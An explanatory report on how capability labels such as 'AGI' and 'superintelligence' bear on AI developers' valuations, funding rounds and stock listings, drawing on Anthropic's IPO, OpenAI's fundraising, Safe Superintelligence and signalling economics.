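# How Capability Labels Such as "Superintelligence" Affect AI Developers' Valuations and Stock Market Listings

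## Background: the labels, the companies and the investors

AI developers describe their systems and goals with *capability labels*, terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" that tell an audience how able an AI system is or will be. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. The companies that use these labels are now among the most highly valued in the world. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Buyers at that price were paying mostly for future profits from systems Anthropic had not yet built, and they had to judge those systems partly by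 what developers say about them.

### Where the labels came from

The term "artificial intelligence" is older than the 1956 workshop that made it famous. It appears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a funding request dated August 31 for ten men to work for two months the following summer. The proposal started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. It listed seven problems to work on, including how to program a computer to use language, how to arrange simulated neurons so that they form concepts, and how a machine might improve itself. The term named a field of study and did not specify how capable a system had to be.

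The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" a term "created explicitly for marketing purposes", which McCarthy chose after an earlier name, "automata studies", had failed. This criticism has some merit, since the four proposers did want money. But they also committed themselves to a specific conjecture and a research plan, which they would not have needed just to market a name.

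The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has two origins. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace people in work such as running a factory or planning a battle, but few people noticed. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes how he arrived at the same term some years later. His working title for a book, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it but liked the alternatives less. A conference series that began in 2006 spread the term among researchers, who used it to distinguish general systems from programs that do one thing, such as play chess.

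OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, later defined AGI in economic terms, describing it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its contract with Microsoft, an early investor, set a profit threshold for "sufficient AGI". According to a *Wired* account that Siegler quotes in *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, the model had to be capable of generating profits of upwards of $100 billion for investors.

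The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought an older word to a wide public. Bostrom tentatively defined superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds" human thinking ability in "virtually all" the fields that matter. Philosophers were discussing a hypothetical, but companies have since adopted the word as a name. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. The A.V. Club notes that President Donald Trump has pushed to rename AI itself "Super Intelligence". Bostrom's definition sets a far higher bar than AGI, but everyday business use often doesn't, and Siegler found *The Wall Street Journal* treating the two terms as synonyms.

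### Why there is no agreed test

The most common definition of AGI is "human-level intelligence". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that this phrase has no fixed reference point. People differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools. Nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine scores across them, or how much time and computing power the machine may use. Until someone settles all of this, two observers can watch the same system do the same work and disagree about whether it has reached human level.

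Researchers have tried to define AGI in incompatible ways. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychologists' tests for people, covering ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weakness in storing long-term memories. Google DeepMind grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. The researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up skills it was not built for. Other definitions are based on jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several of these approaches, including "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. An investor would mainly want to know how many professions a system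 could carry out, which a score of 57% on psychological tests does not show.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies the rival definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definition based on task performance. It did not hold under DeepMind's ladder, the psychological battery or Chollet's approach, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labor. The individual results carry limited weight today because one author chose the definitions and scored them, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. They still show that whether the same systems count as AGI depends on the definition used.

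The term "superintelligence" is even less precise, because Bostrom's definition sets no threshold for "greatly" or "virtually all". A system might beat every living mathematician and still do poorly at running an office for a month, and it is unclear how many such gaps a superintelligence may have. Researchers have no clear consensus on what "AI" means either, as Goertzel concedes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023).

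*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which people hear a familiar term and assume that everyone means the same thing by it. This matters for valuations because two investors who both expect AGI by 2030 may be pricing quite different businesses. Aguilera Briones goes further and argues that whoever sets the working definition decides when a company can announce that it has reached AGI, and that the announcement moves valuations. This is plausible, but Aguilera Briones asserts the effect on valuations without measuring it.

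The labels may still be accurate. Capability rose fast in 2026, and one of the plainer measures is ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, made up of puzzles that people solve easily. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Hype* means claims that go beyond the evidence available when someone makes them. A claim that the evidence supports is not hype, even if the person making it stands to profit from it.

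### How a company gets a price

A *valuation* is the price put on a whole company. A private company, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, gets one when it raises money in a *funding round*. Investors buy new shares at an agreed price, and the valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares.

Suppose a developer has 90 million shares, and an investor pays $100 million for 10 million new ones, or $10 a share. At that price, all 100 million shares are valued at $1 billion. This is the *post-money* valuation; the *pre-money* valuation, which excludes the new cash, is $900 million. The investor bought only a tenth of the company, but that sale set the price for the other nine tenths. If a more exciting account of the future had persuaded the investor to pay $12 a share, the investor would have paid an extra $20 million, and the valuation would have been $200 million higher.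 Anything that sways the few people negotiating the price, including a label, therefore has a magnified effect on the valuation.

Real rounds can involve selling a much smaller share of the company. OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the plan to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports. Twenty billion dollars would buy about 1.6% of the company. By November 6 OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The round was still open at the start of December, and Pritchard (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* that OpenAI was extending it.

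A listed company's valuation is based on the latest share price on the exchange instead of a negotiated price. A company usually becomes listed through an *initial public offering* (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares offered were roughly 5% of the company. Once they were listed, anyone could trade them, and the company's valuation changed with the share price.

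Valuations based on the same share price can differ because they use different share counts. Anthropic's shares ended their first day at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values the company at about $1.75 trillion at that price, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. The larger figure implies about 18 billion shares and the smaller one about 13 billion. Counts can differ this much when one of them includes shares that a company has promised, to employees for example, but not yet issued. A reader who compares one company's larger figure with another's smaller one could see a premium of several hundred billion dollars that does not exist.

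Before an IPO, a company must publish a *prospectus*, a legal document that describes the company to buyers of its shares. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a filing called the S-1. It contains the company's accounts and a list of risks to buyers. Anthropic's list included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Until a developer publishes a prospectus, outsiders know its finances mostly from leaks and what it chooses to announce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an IPO in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, and EconoTimes now puts the company's IPO in the first half of 2027.

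The figures below are for the main companies in early December 2026. The Anthropic figure comes from ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

| Company | Status | Latest valuation | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Nearly $2.2 trillion | December 3, 2026 | ABC Bourse |
| OpenAI | Private | $1.25 trillion (target; round still open) | December 1, 2026 | EconoTimes |
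| SpaceX (rockets, satellites and the Grok models) | Listed since June 2026 | About $1.95 trillion | November 19, 2026 | ABC News |
| Microsoft (has its own AI group) | Listed | $3.8 trillion | November 19, 2026 | ABC News |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | Listed | $3.6 trillion | November 19, 2026 | ABC News |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | No price of its own | – | – |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta | No price of its own | – | – |

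When an AI laboratory is part of a larger group, a label's effect on the group's share price is hard to separate from the effects of its other businesses. Investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind alone, for example, only in its parent, Alphabet, which also sells advertising and cloud computing. SpaceX poses a similar difficulty because it had a successful rocket business before it had much AI.

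The prices are also volatile. Anthropic's shares were up 9% on December 3. The next morning they touched a record $124.17 and then fell to $114.44, 5.45% below the previous close, as TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reports. That fall equals about $120 billion in market value. Swings this large make it hard to isolate the effect of a label on the price.

### Who hears the label

Developers use the same capability labels when addressing investors, engineers they hope to hire, customers they hope to win, and governments that may buy or regulate their systems.

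Bold terms are useful with investors. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off". Many academics doubted these predictions at the time. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, conducted before the gains of 2026, over three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

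Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at AI companies. If so, a label that strikes a skeptical professor as marketing may attract the engineers a developer wants to hire. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that talk of super-AI sets off an "immune reaction" in politicians and the public because it sounds like science fiction.

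Some executives have tried to soften the word "superintelligence" by adding an adjective. Siegler describes how Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began to speak of "personal superintelligence", which he contrasted with other laboratories' wish to automate all economically productive work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, offered "humanist superintelligence", for problems in education, energy and medicine. Siegler dismisses these phrases as marketing, and they may be, but the adjectives also show which objections the speakers expected. The prospect of automating most paid work might lead investors to expect enormous profits from superintelligence, and might lead employees or voters to dread it. A label can therefore raise the price investors will pay for a company's shares while also losing it customers or goodwill in government, and the share price reflects only the net effect.

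### Three explanations of a high price

Suppose a developer starts to talk about superintelligence and its valuation doubles over the next year. The word may have raised investors' expectations. The developer's systems may also have improved, and investors would have paid more whatever the company called them. Or customers may have spent more.

Anthropic illustrates how hard it is to separate the effects of capability labels, actual capability and revenue on a company's valuation. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, according to Tangermann, and growth like that could support a very high price without any label. Yet the company also lost $42 billion that year. Its investors must be counting on profits well in the future, and those profits depend on how capable later systems turn out to be, which is what a capability label describes. Better systems bring in revenue, and both make a bold label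 easier to believe, so all three tend to rise together. But OpenAI lowered its target valuation during the same autumn in which its newest model nearly cleared ARC-AGI-2, so capability alone does not determine what investors will pay.

Cases are most useful for separating the effects of label, capability and revenue when only one of them changes. A company that changes its name but keeps the same products and sales comes closest to isolating the label. A model that does much better than expected on a test, before anyone has paid to use it, comes closest to isolating capability. Revenue is the easiest of the three to measure once a company has published its accounts, but changes in it are the hardest to attribute to a label.

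## How a claim about future capability enters a valuation

An investor who buys shares in an AI developer is buying a mixture of possible futures. In most of them the company is an ordinary software business. In a few it owns systems that can do a large part of the world's paid work. The usual way to price such a mixture is to multiply the company's value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and then add up the results:

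V = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

The probabilities add up to 1, and each value is in today's money.

Suppose investors think a developer has a 2% chance of building a superintelligence and being worth $20 trillion, and would otherwise be worth $100 billion as an ordinary business. The ordinary outcome contributes 98% of $100 billion, or $98 billion, and the superintelligence outcome contributes 2% of $20 trillion, or $400 billion. The company's expected value is therefore $498 billion, about four fifths of which comes from an outcome its investors consider very unlikely. If they raise their estimate of that chance from 2% to 3%, the expected value rises by $199 billion to $697 billion, an increase of about twice what the company would be worth as an ordinary business.

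Investors can check an ordinary business against its accounts and its competitors, but no company has yet built a superintelligence and sold its services, so nobody can estimate the probability of success to within a percentage point. A label that shifts an investor's estimate slightly, such as from 2% to 3%, could change the price a great deal.

A label can also work on the date. Investors discount money that arrives later. If they require a return of 15% a year, $20 trillion in ten years' time is worth about $4.9 trillion now, and $20 trillion in five years' time is worth about $9.9 trillion. Persuading them that superintelligence will come five years sooner doubles the value of that outcome, just as doubling its probability would. (The $20 trillion in the example is already in today's money. After a ten-year wait the company would have to be worth about $81 trillion, some 21 times what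 Microsoft was worth in November 2026.)

The extraordinary outcome also requires the developer to keep the profits. If three companies build equally good systems in the same year, they will compete on price, and customers will get most of the benefit. A developer with a 4% chance of building a superintelligence, and an even chance of profiting hugely if it does, has only the 2% chance in the example. The word "superintelligence" is relevant only to the 4%.

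### When a label should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. An investor multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence from a company that will succeed divided by the probability of seeing it from one that will fail. If 90% of the developers that will succeed describe their goal as superintelligence, and 60% of those that will fail do too, the ratio is 1.5. The odds become 3 to 98, and the probability rises to about 2.97%. In the example, this raises the valuation to about $691 billion.

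But the developers that are going to fail will also adopt the word if they see that it is worth $193 billion. Once 90% of both groups use it, the ratio is 1, and the probability should stay at 2%.

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that carry no direct expense or penalty for the speaker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models one party, here a founder, who knows something that the other, here an investor, does not. The founder sends a message, and the investor acts on it. In the paper's main worked case, the hidden fact, here the company's quality, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the founder wants the investor to treat it as somewhat higher than it is. If the founder wants it treated as 0.1 higher, the founder can credibly say only whether quality is above or below 0.3. If the investor believed more precise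 claims, the founder would be tempted to exaggerate. If the founder wants an extra 0.25 or more, the investor should ignore the message.

A founder who wants only the highest possible price is in that last position. But founders and investors also share some interests. If a founder plans to do research for years, both the founder and investors who want a product soon are better off avoiding each other. A label that describes the plan helps them do so. Investors can then learn from the label what a company intends to do, but not whether it can do it.

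Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how a claim about ability can be believable when backing it up costs more for people who lack the ability. In Spence's example, employers cannot tell workers who produce 2 units from workers who produce 1. Education adds nothing to output, but each unit of it costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive worker gets the education, spending 0.75 to earn 1 more. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain and so doesn't get it, which lets employers tell the two apart.

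A signal is credible when it costs a weak sender more than a strong one, so expense alone is not enough. Heavy capital spending, for instance, is a credible signal only if it hurts a developer with poor prospects more than one with good prospects. A test score that an outside body has checked is usually better evidence than either spending or a label, because a weak developer cannot get the score at any price it can afford.

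### Why a label might work anyway

Investors copy one another, which is the first of several reasons to doubt this reasoning's conclusion that the label "superintelligence" should be worth close to nothing by now. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how such copying can go wrong in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Each investor studies a company privately and then sees what earlier investors did. If the first two invest, a third whose own study was unfavorable may reasonably decide that two favorable studies outweigh one unfavorable one, and invest too. The third would have invested whatever their own study found, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and also follows the first two. A label would therefore need to sway only the first one or two investors for everyone else to follow.

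Investors also have limited attention, and Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found in *All That Glitters* (2008) that individual investors tend to buy shares that are in the news. They choose from thousands of companies when buying but mostly from the few they own when selling, so attention brings in more buyers than sellers. The effect was weaker among professionals. A striking label should therefore help a listed company more than a private laboratory seeking money from a small number of venture firms.

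Managers may also adopt a label because investors already pay high prices for companies that have it. In *A Catering Theory of Dividends* (2004), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler compared the prices that US investors paid, relative to book value, for companies that did and did not pay dividends. When investors paid a premium for dividends, more companies started to pay them, because managers were catering to that demand. Adopting a label costs less than paying a dividend, and even renaming a company takes little more effort. Catering complicates the evidence on labels, because it links them to high prices even if a label does not affect the price of the company that adopts it.

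One developer's valuation can also influence another's. In *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue that OpenAI's valuation became an *anchor*, a first number from which people adjust too little when they judge something else. They define a "capability realization rate", the share of a company's AI potential that it has turned into business results, and suggest that investors often price the potential as if the rate were 100%. Their main example is OpenAI, whose valuation rose from $29 billion in early 2023 to about $80 billion a year later on very little revenue. The idea is sensible, but the rate can't really be measured because nobody can observe a company's total AI potential. They did not test the effect of labels either.

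A high price can make the claim behind it more likely to come true. The venture firm Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era* describes a "flywheel" in which bigger stories attract more capital, the capital buys researchers and computing power, and the resulting systems make the story more believable. In the worked example, suppose that a label brings in an extra $10 billion for chips, which raise the chance of success from 2% to 2.2%. The company's value then rises by almost $40 billion, even if the label had no basis when the founders chose it.

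The flywheel is a plausible story from a firm that invests in startups, but the firm offers no measurements to support it. Rivals can use the same label to compete for the same people and chips, which would cancel out much of the gain. The flywheel can also slow down, as OpenAI's reduced target valuation suggests.

### Safe Superintelligence

Companies that raise money before they have a product come closest to a test of how claims about future capability affect valuations, because revenue cannot explain their price. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. SSI relies heavily on the label "superintelligence", which its website calls "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". The site also makes a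 claim about timing, opening with the statement that superintelligence is "within reach".

In September 2024, when it had ten employees, SSI raised $1 billion in its first round at a reported valuation of $5 billion, or $500 million per employee (Business Day, 2024). The investors were Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel and NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. Gross said SSI wanted investors who understood that it would spend a couple of years on research before bringing anything to market, and founders and investors both want that kind of message to be accurate.

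SSI's reported valuation then rose by half in eleven days. On February 7, 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* described early talks about a second funding round. On February 18, Fortune (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that the valuation was now over $30 billion, with the venture firm Greenoaks Capital Partners investing $500 million. SSI had no revenue and had announced nothing between the two reports. The reports came from different anonymous sources, so the true valuation may have changed less than this. But the increase looks more like the result of investors bidding against one another than of a new estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

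By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) was valued at $32 billion and Alphabet and Nvidia had invested in it, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Computing's *Alphabet and Nvidia back Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence* puts the round at $2 billion and also lists Lightspeed Venture Partners as an investor, along with Andreessen Horowitz and DST Global, which had invested in the first round.

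Nvidia invested in SSI again in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the amount, but SSI said the money would multiply its computing power tenfold within a year and that its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) estimates the investment at about $5 billion. It also repeated a rumor, which it traced to an SSI investor, that a first model would appear within days, but none did. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), puts the total SSI has raised at about $8 billion and its staff at roughly 50. As of November 14, 2026, FutureSearch could find no model, product, paper or public demonstration from SSI in the 29 months since its founding.

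SSI's $32 billion valuation is weak evidence of what investors believed, because the same price fits very different odds of success. If success would make SSI worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worth nothing, the formula implies a 3.2% chance of success. If success would make it worth $20 trillion, the implied chance is 0.16%. An investor could therefore have paid that price while thinking SSI was very unlikely to build superintelligence.

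Even if Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had failed, its investors would probably have recovered some money, because large companies pay heavily for AI teams. Foundation Capital describes Meta's $15 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, as in effect a way to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta also offered to buy SSI, which declined, according to a headline in Globes. The possibility of such a deal supports a minimum price for any laboratory with famous researchers, whatever its name.

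SSI's refusal to sell products is not a credible signal of capability, even though it gives up revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic collect. Spence's condition requires a signal to cost weaker companies more than stronger ones, but a laboratory with an excellent system gives up far more revenue by selling nothing than a laboratory with no system does. Turning down Meta is better evidence, because founders who privately thought their research was going nowhere would have had the most to gain from selling the company.

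### The name or the founders

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold, to $32 billion, between September 2024 and April 2025, while its name stayed the same. The name alone cannot account for the rise, although investors may have come to value the word "superintelligence" more. Some of the rise was part of a general increase in AI valuations. Reuters noted that OpenAI was in talks during those months to double its own valuation to $300 billion, and $32 billion may have looked modest beside that. Adjusting for a doubling like OpenAI's leaves a roughly threefold increase specific to SSI.

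The explanations investors and reporters gave at the time were mostly about Sutskever. He had helped to create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the modern boom in neural networks, and had started the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models. Reuters attributed investors' interest to this reputation and to the new research approach that Sutskever said SSI was pursuing. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, published by the venture firm Radical Ventures, gives much the same explanation. It says that whom SSI had assembled, what it was pursuing and how much capital was ready to follow mattered, rather than what it had demonstrated. The reference to what SSI was pursuing leaves open the possibility that the label had some influence, and the reference to capital ready to follow sounds a good deal like a cascade, in which investors follow one another.

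Many similar laboratories don't use the word "superintelligence". GeekWire's *The Virgin Unicorns* counts about a dozen that had raised more than $29 billion in total, at a combined valuation of nearly $130 billion, without releasing a commercial product. Low (2026) lists several smaller ones. However, Recursive Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, uses the same label as SSI and aims to build AI that improves its own code. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by the company's investor GV, gives the terms of an early funding round.

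| Laboratory | "Superintelligence" in its name | Money raised | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | No | $16.2 billion in total | $38 billion | GeekWire |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | $3 billion before July 2026 | $32 billion | GeekWire |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No | $2 billion in total | $12 billion | GeekWire |
| Reflection AI | No | $2 billion in October 2025 | $8 billion | Low |
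| Recursive Superintelligence | Yes | $650 million in one round | $4.65 billion | GV |
| Humans& | No | $480 million in one round | $4.48 billion | Low |
| Flapping Airplanes | No | $180 million in one round | $1.5 billion | Low |

One of the two laboratories that use the label is valued at seven times the other. The most valuable laboratory on the list, Project Prometheus, does not use the label, but Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is a co-founder. These valuations seem to track the founders' fame more closely than the use of the label.

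However, the cash each company holds distorts the ranking. If these are post-money valuations, up to $16.2 billion of Prometheus's $38 billion is cash. Excluding cash, investors valued Prometheus's prospects at $21.8 billion or more and SSI's at about $29 billion, which could lend some support to the view that labels raise valuations.

The closest match in the table is between Recursive Superintelligence and Humans&, which wants to build AI that helps people collaborate. Without the new money, each company's valuation is exactly $4 billion, although only one has "superintelligence" in its name. This doesn't prove that the label is worthless, because the companies have different founders and Humans& may well talk about superintelligence in private meetings. But if the word reliably added even a fifth to a price, the difference ought to show in a pair like this.

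Reflection AI, which is building an open-source model, is another comparison. Data providers widely cite a later round, in spring 2026, that valued it at $25 billion before the new investment, though FutureSearch does not count that round as firmly confirmed. If the figure is right, Reflection's valuation more than tripled in about half a year, which suggests that a company without "superintelligence" in its name can rise steeply in value before it has large revenue.

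### What large investors can see

A good reason to expect labels to have small effects in private rounds is that the buyers know much more than the public. A fund about to invest a billion dollars can ask for accounts, customer contracts and test results for unreleased models. Once it has seen these, the label on the company's website should hardly change its estimate of the company's value.

NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI in July after "obtaining rare access" to the company's closely guarded research. NVIDIA employs many people who can judge such work, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, justified the deal by citing Sutskever's past breakthroughs. NVIDIA also made what it called a significant investment in Thinking Machines Lab, whose name contains no capability label, again alongside a deal for NVIDIA's newest chips.

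Private access is still only a partial explanation. SSI was three months old in September 2024, so its first investors could have had little research to inspect. The public also cannot check what Nvidia saw, and some accounts have already exaggerated it. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) says Nvidia reported that SSI had reached significant research milestones, but Nvidia's announcement contains no such statement. Even investors who could see all of today's research could not tell from it whether the chance of superintelligence is 2% or 3%.

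Nvidia also had a reason to invest that other shareholders lack, because SSI will spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia invested $5 billion, SSI spent all of it on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia kept 70 cents of each dollar as gross profit, the stake would have cost Nvidia only $1.5 billion. Nvidia gets no such discount if it could have sold the same chips to someone else, as it often can when chips are scarce. Alphabet, which also sells SSI chips, is in a similar position. The price a supplier pays is therefore weaker evidence of a laboratory's value than the same price paid by a pension fund.

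FutureSearch has a stranger objection to treating these prices as evidence that investors believe the label. Anthropic and OpenAI are openly trying to automate AI research, and FutureSearch argues that if they succeed soon, a new laboratory with 50 people will never catch up. On this view, investors in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) must be betting against superintelligence, or at least against the kind that improves itself quickly. That conclusion goes too far. Alphabet and Nvidia have backed SSI, but Alphabet has also invested in Anthropic and Nvidia in OpenAI, so for them SSI may be a modest hedge in case the leaders' methods stall and Sutskever's do not. The argument does show that an investor can put a large sum into SSI without expecting superintelligence.

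Well-informed investors can have reason to pay more for a company because of a label they don't believe. Venture funds make money by selling their shares later, often after an IPO, to people who haven't seen private test results. If a fund expects those buyers to pay an extra 10% because of the word "superintelligence", it can rationally pay some of that premium today.

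## Why developers choose one label over another

Developers have good reason to choose their labels carefully if later buyers may pay extra for them. The leading developers changed theirs several times between 2023 and 2026, with the aim of attracting researchers and reassuring customers as well as appealing to investors. OpenAI also had to consider its contract with Microsoft, under which the term "AGI" could affect which company received billions of dollars.

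### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

In 2023 the fashionable term was "AGI". Microsoft researchers wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed "sparks" of it, and Elon Musk founded xAI that March to build it. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas" and that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led researchers in chants of "Feel the AGI!" OpenAI also used "superintelligence", but mainly to describe a danger, and in July it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control a superintelligent system.

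In July 2024 OpenAI adopted a five-level scale of progress whose top level was AI able to do the work of an organization. Fortune (2024) criticized the scale for not making clear where AGI fell on it or whether it included superintelligence. Sam Altman largely conceded this in January 2025, when he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that some people would call any of the five levels AGI. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, he wrote a day later that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning to superintelligence.

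Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June 2025, and on July 30 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence". In August OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as a "significant step" toward AGI (Milmo and Kerr, *‘It’s missing something’*, 2025). That same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term". Microsoft announced "humanist superintelligence" on November 6, and by December Amazon was describing its goal as "useful general intelligence" (*Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*, 2025). The word "superintelligence" then spread beyond the industry, and in September 2026 the US executive branch made "Super Intelligence" its official replacement for "AI".

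### Adjectives that suit the business

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg explicitly set the company apart from laboratories that want to automate all work. He also predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", with smart glasses as their main computers. That shift would favor Meta, which sells smart glasses and owns Facebook and Instagram, over Microsoft, which sells productivity software.

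Zuckerberg's letter came out on the day of Meta's quarterly results, hours before the call with investors. The timing fits a message for shareholders, although a company might also choose results day because reporters are paying attention. *Meta*, a note by the consultancy Forrester, treated the letter as part of a longer reinvention from a social media company to a metaverse company and now to a superintelligence company. Forrester thought the change could help Meta remain a growth company if an antitrust case or worsening public opinion hurt its apps.

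The word "humanist" lets Microsoft keep the exciting term "superintelligence" while promising something it can deliver much sooner. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) defines superintelligence as going far beyond human performance at all tasks, but describes the humanist kind as tending toward "domain specific" systems with limited autonomy. His example is medical diagnosis, where a Microsoft system solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases. He writes that human doctors reach about 20% at most on the same cases. The result is impressive, but it would not meet Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all fields. If one field were enough, a chess program would already have counted as a superintelligence in the 1990s.

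Amazon instead chose a less exciting label, "useful general intelligence", which it described as AI that "makes us smarter and gives us more agency". It stressed practical tools that make customers more productive, a natural pitch for a company that rents computing to businesses. There is less direct evidence of Amazon's motive than of Meta's, since Amazon did not name the rivals it had in mind.

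Anthropic has mostly avoided both words. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he dislikes "AGI" and has "always thought of it as a marketing term". He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He has called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Although "powerful AI" sounds more modest, an investor who believes this description should expect at least as much as one who believes in AGI. It also helps that outsiders can check parts of the description, such as whether the system proves unsolved theorems or works alone for weeks.

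| Developer | Label | Date | What the developer means by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | 2018 charter | Autonomous systems that beat people at most economically valuable work |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence | January 2025 (as its main goal) | What comes after AGI |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | July 2025 | A system for each person that helps with that person's own goals |
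| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | November 2025 | Very capable AI, often for one field, that stays under human control |
| Amazon | Useful general intelligence | By December 2025 | Practical AI that gives people more agency |

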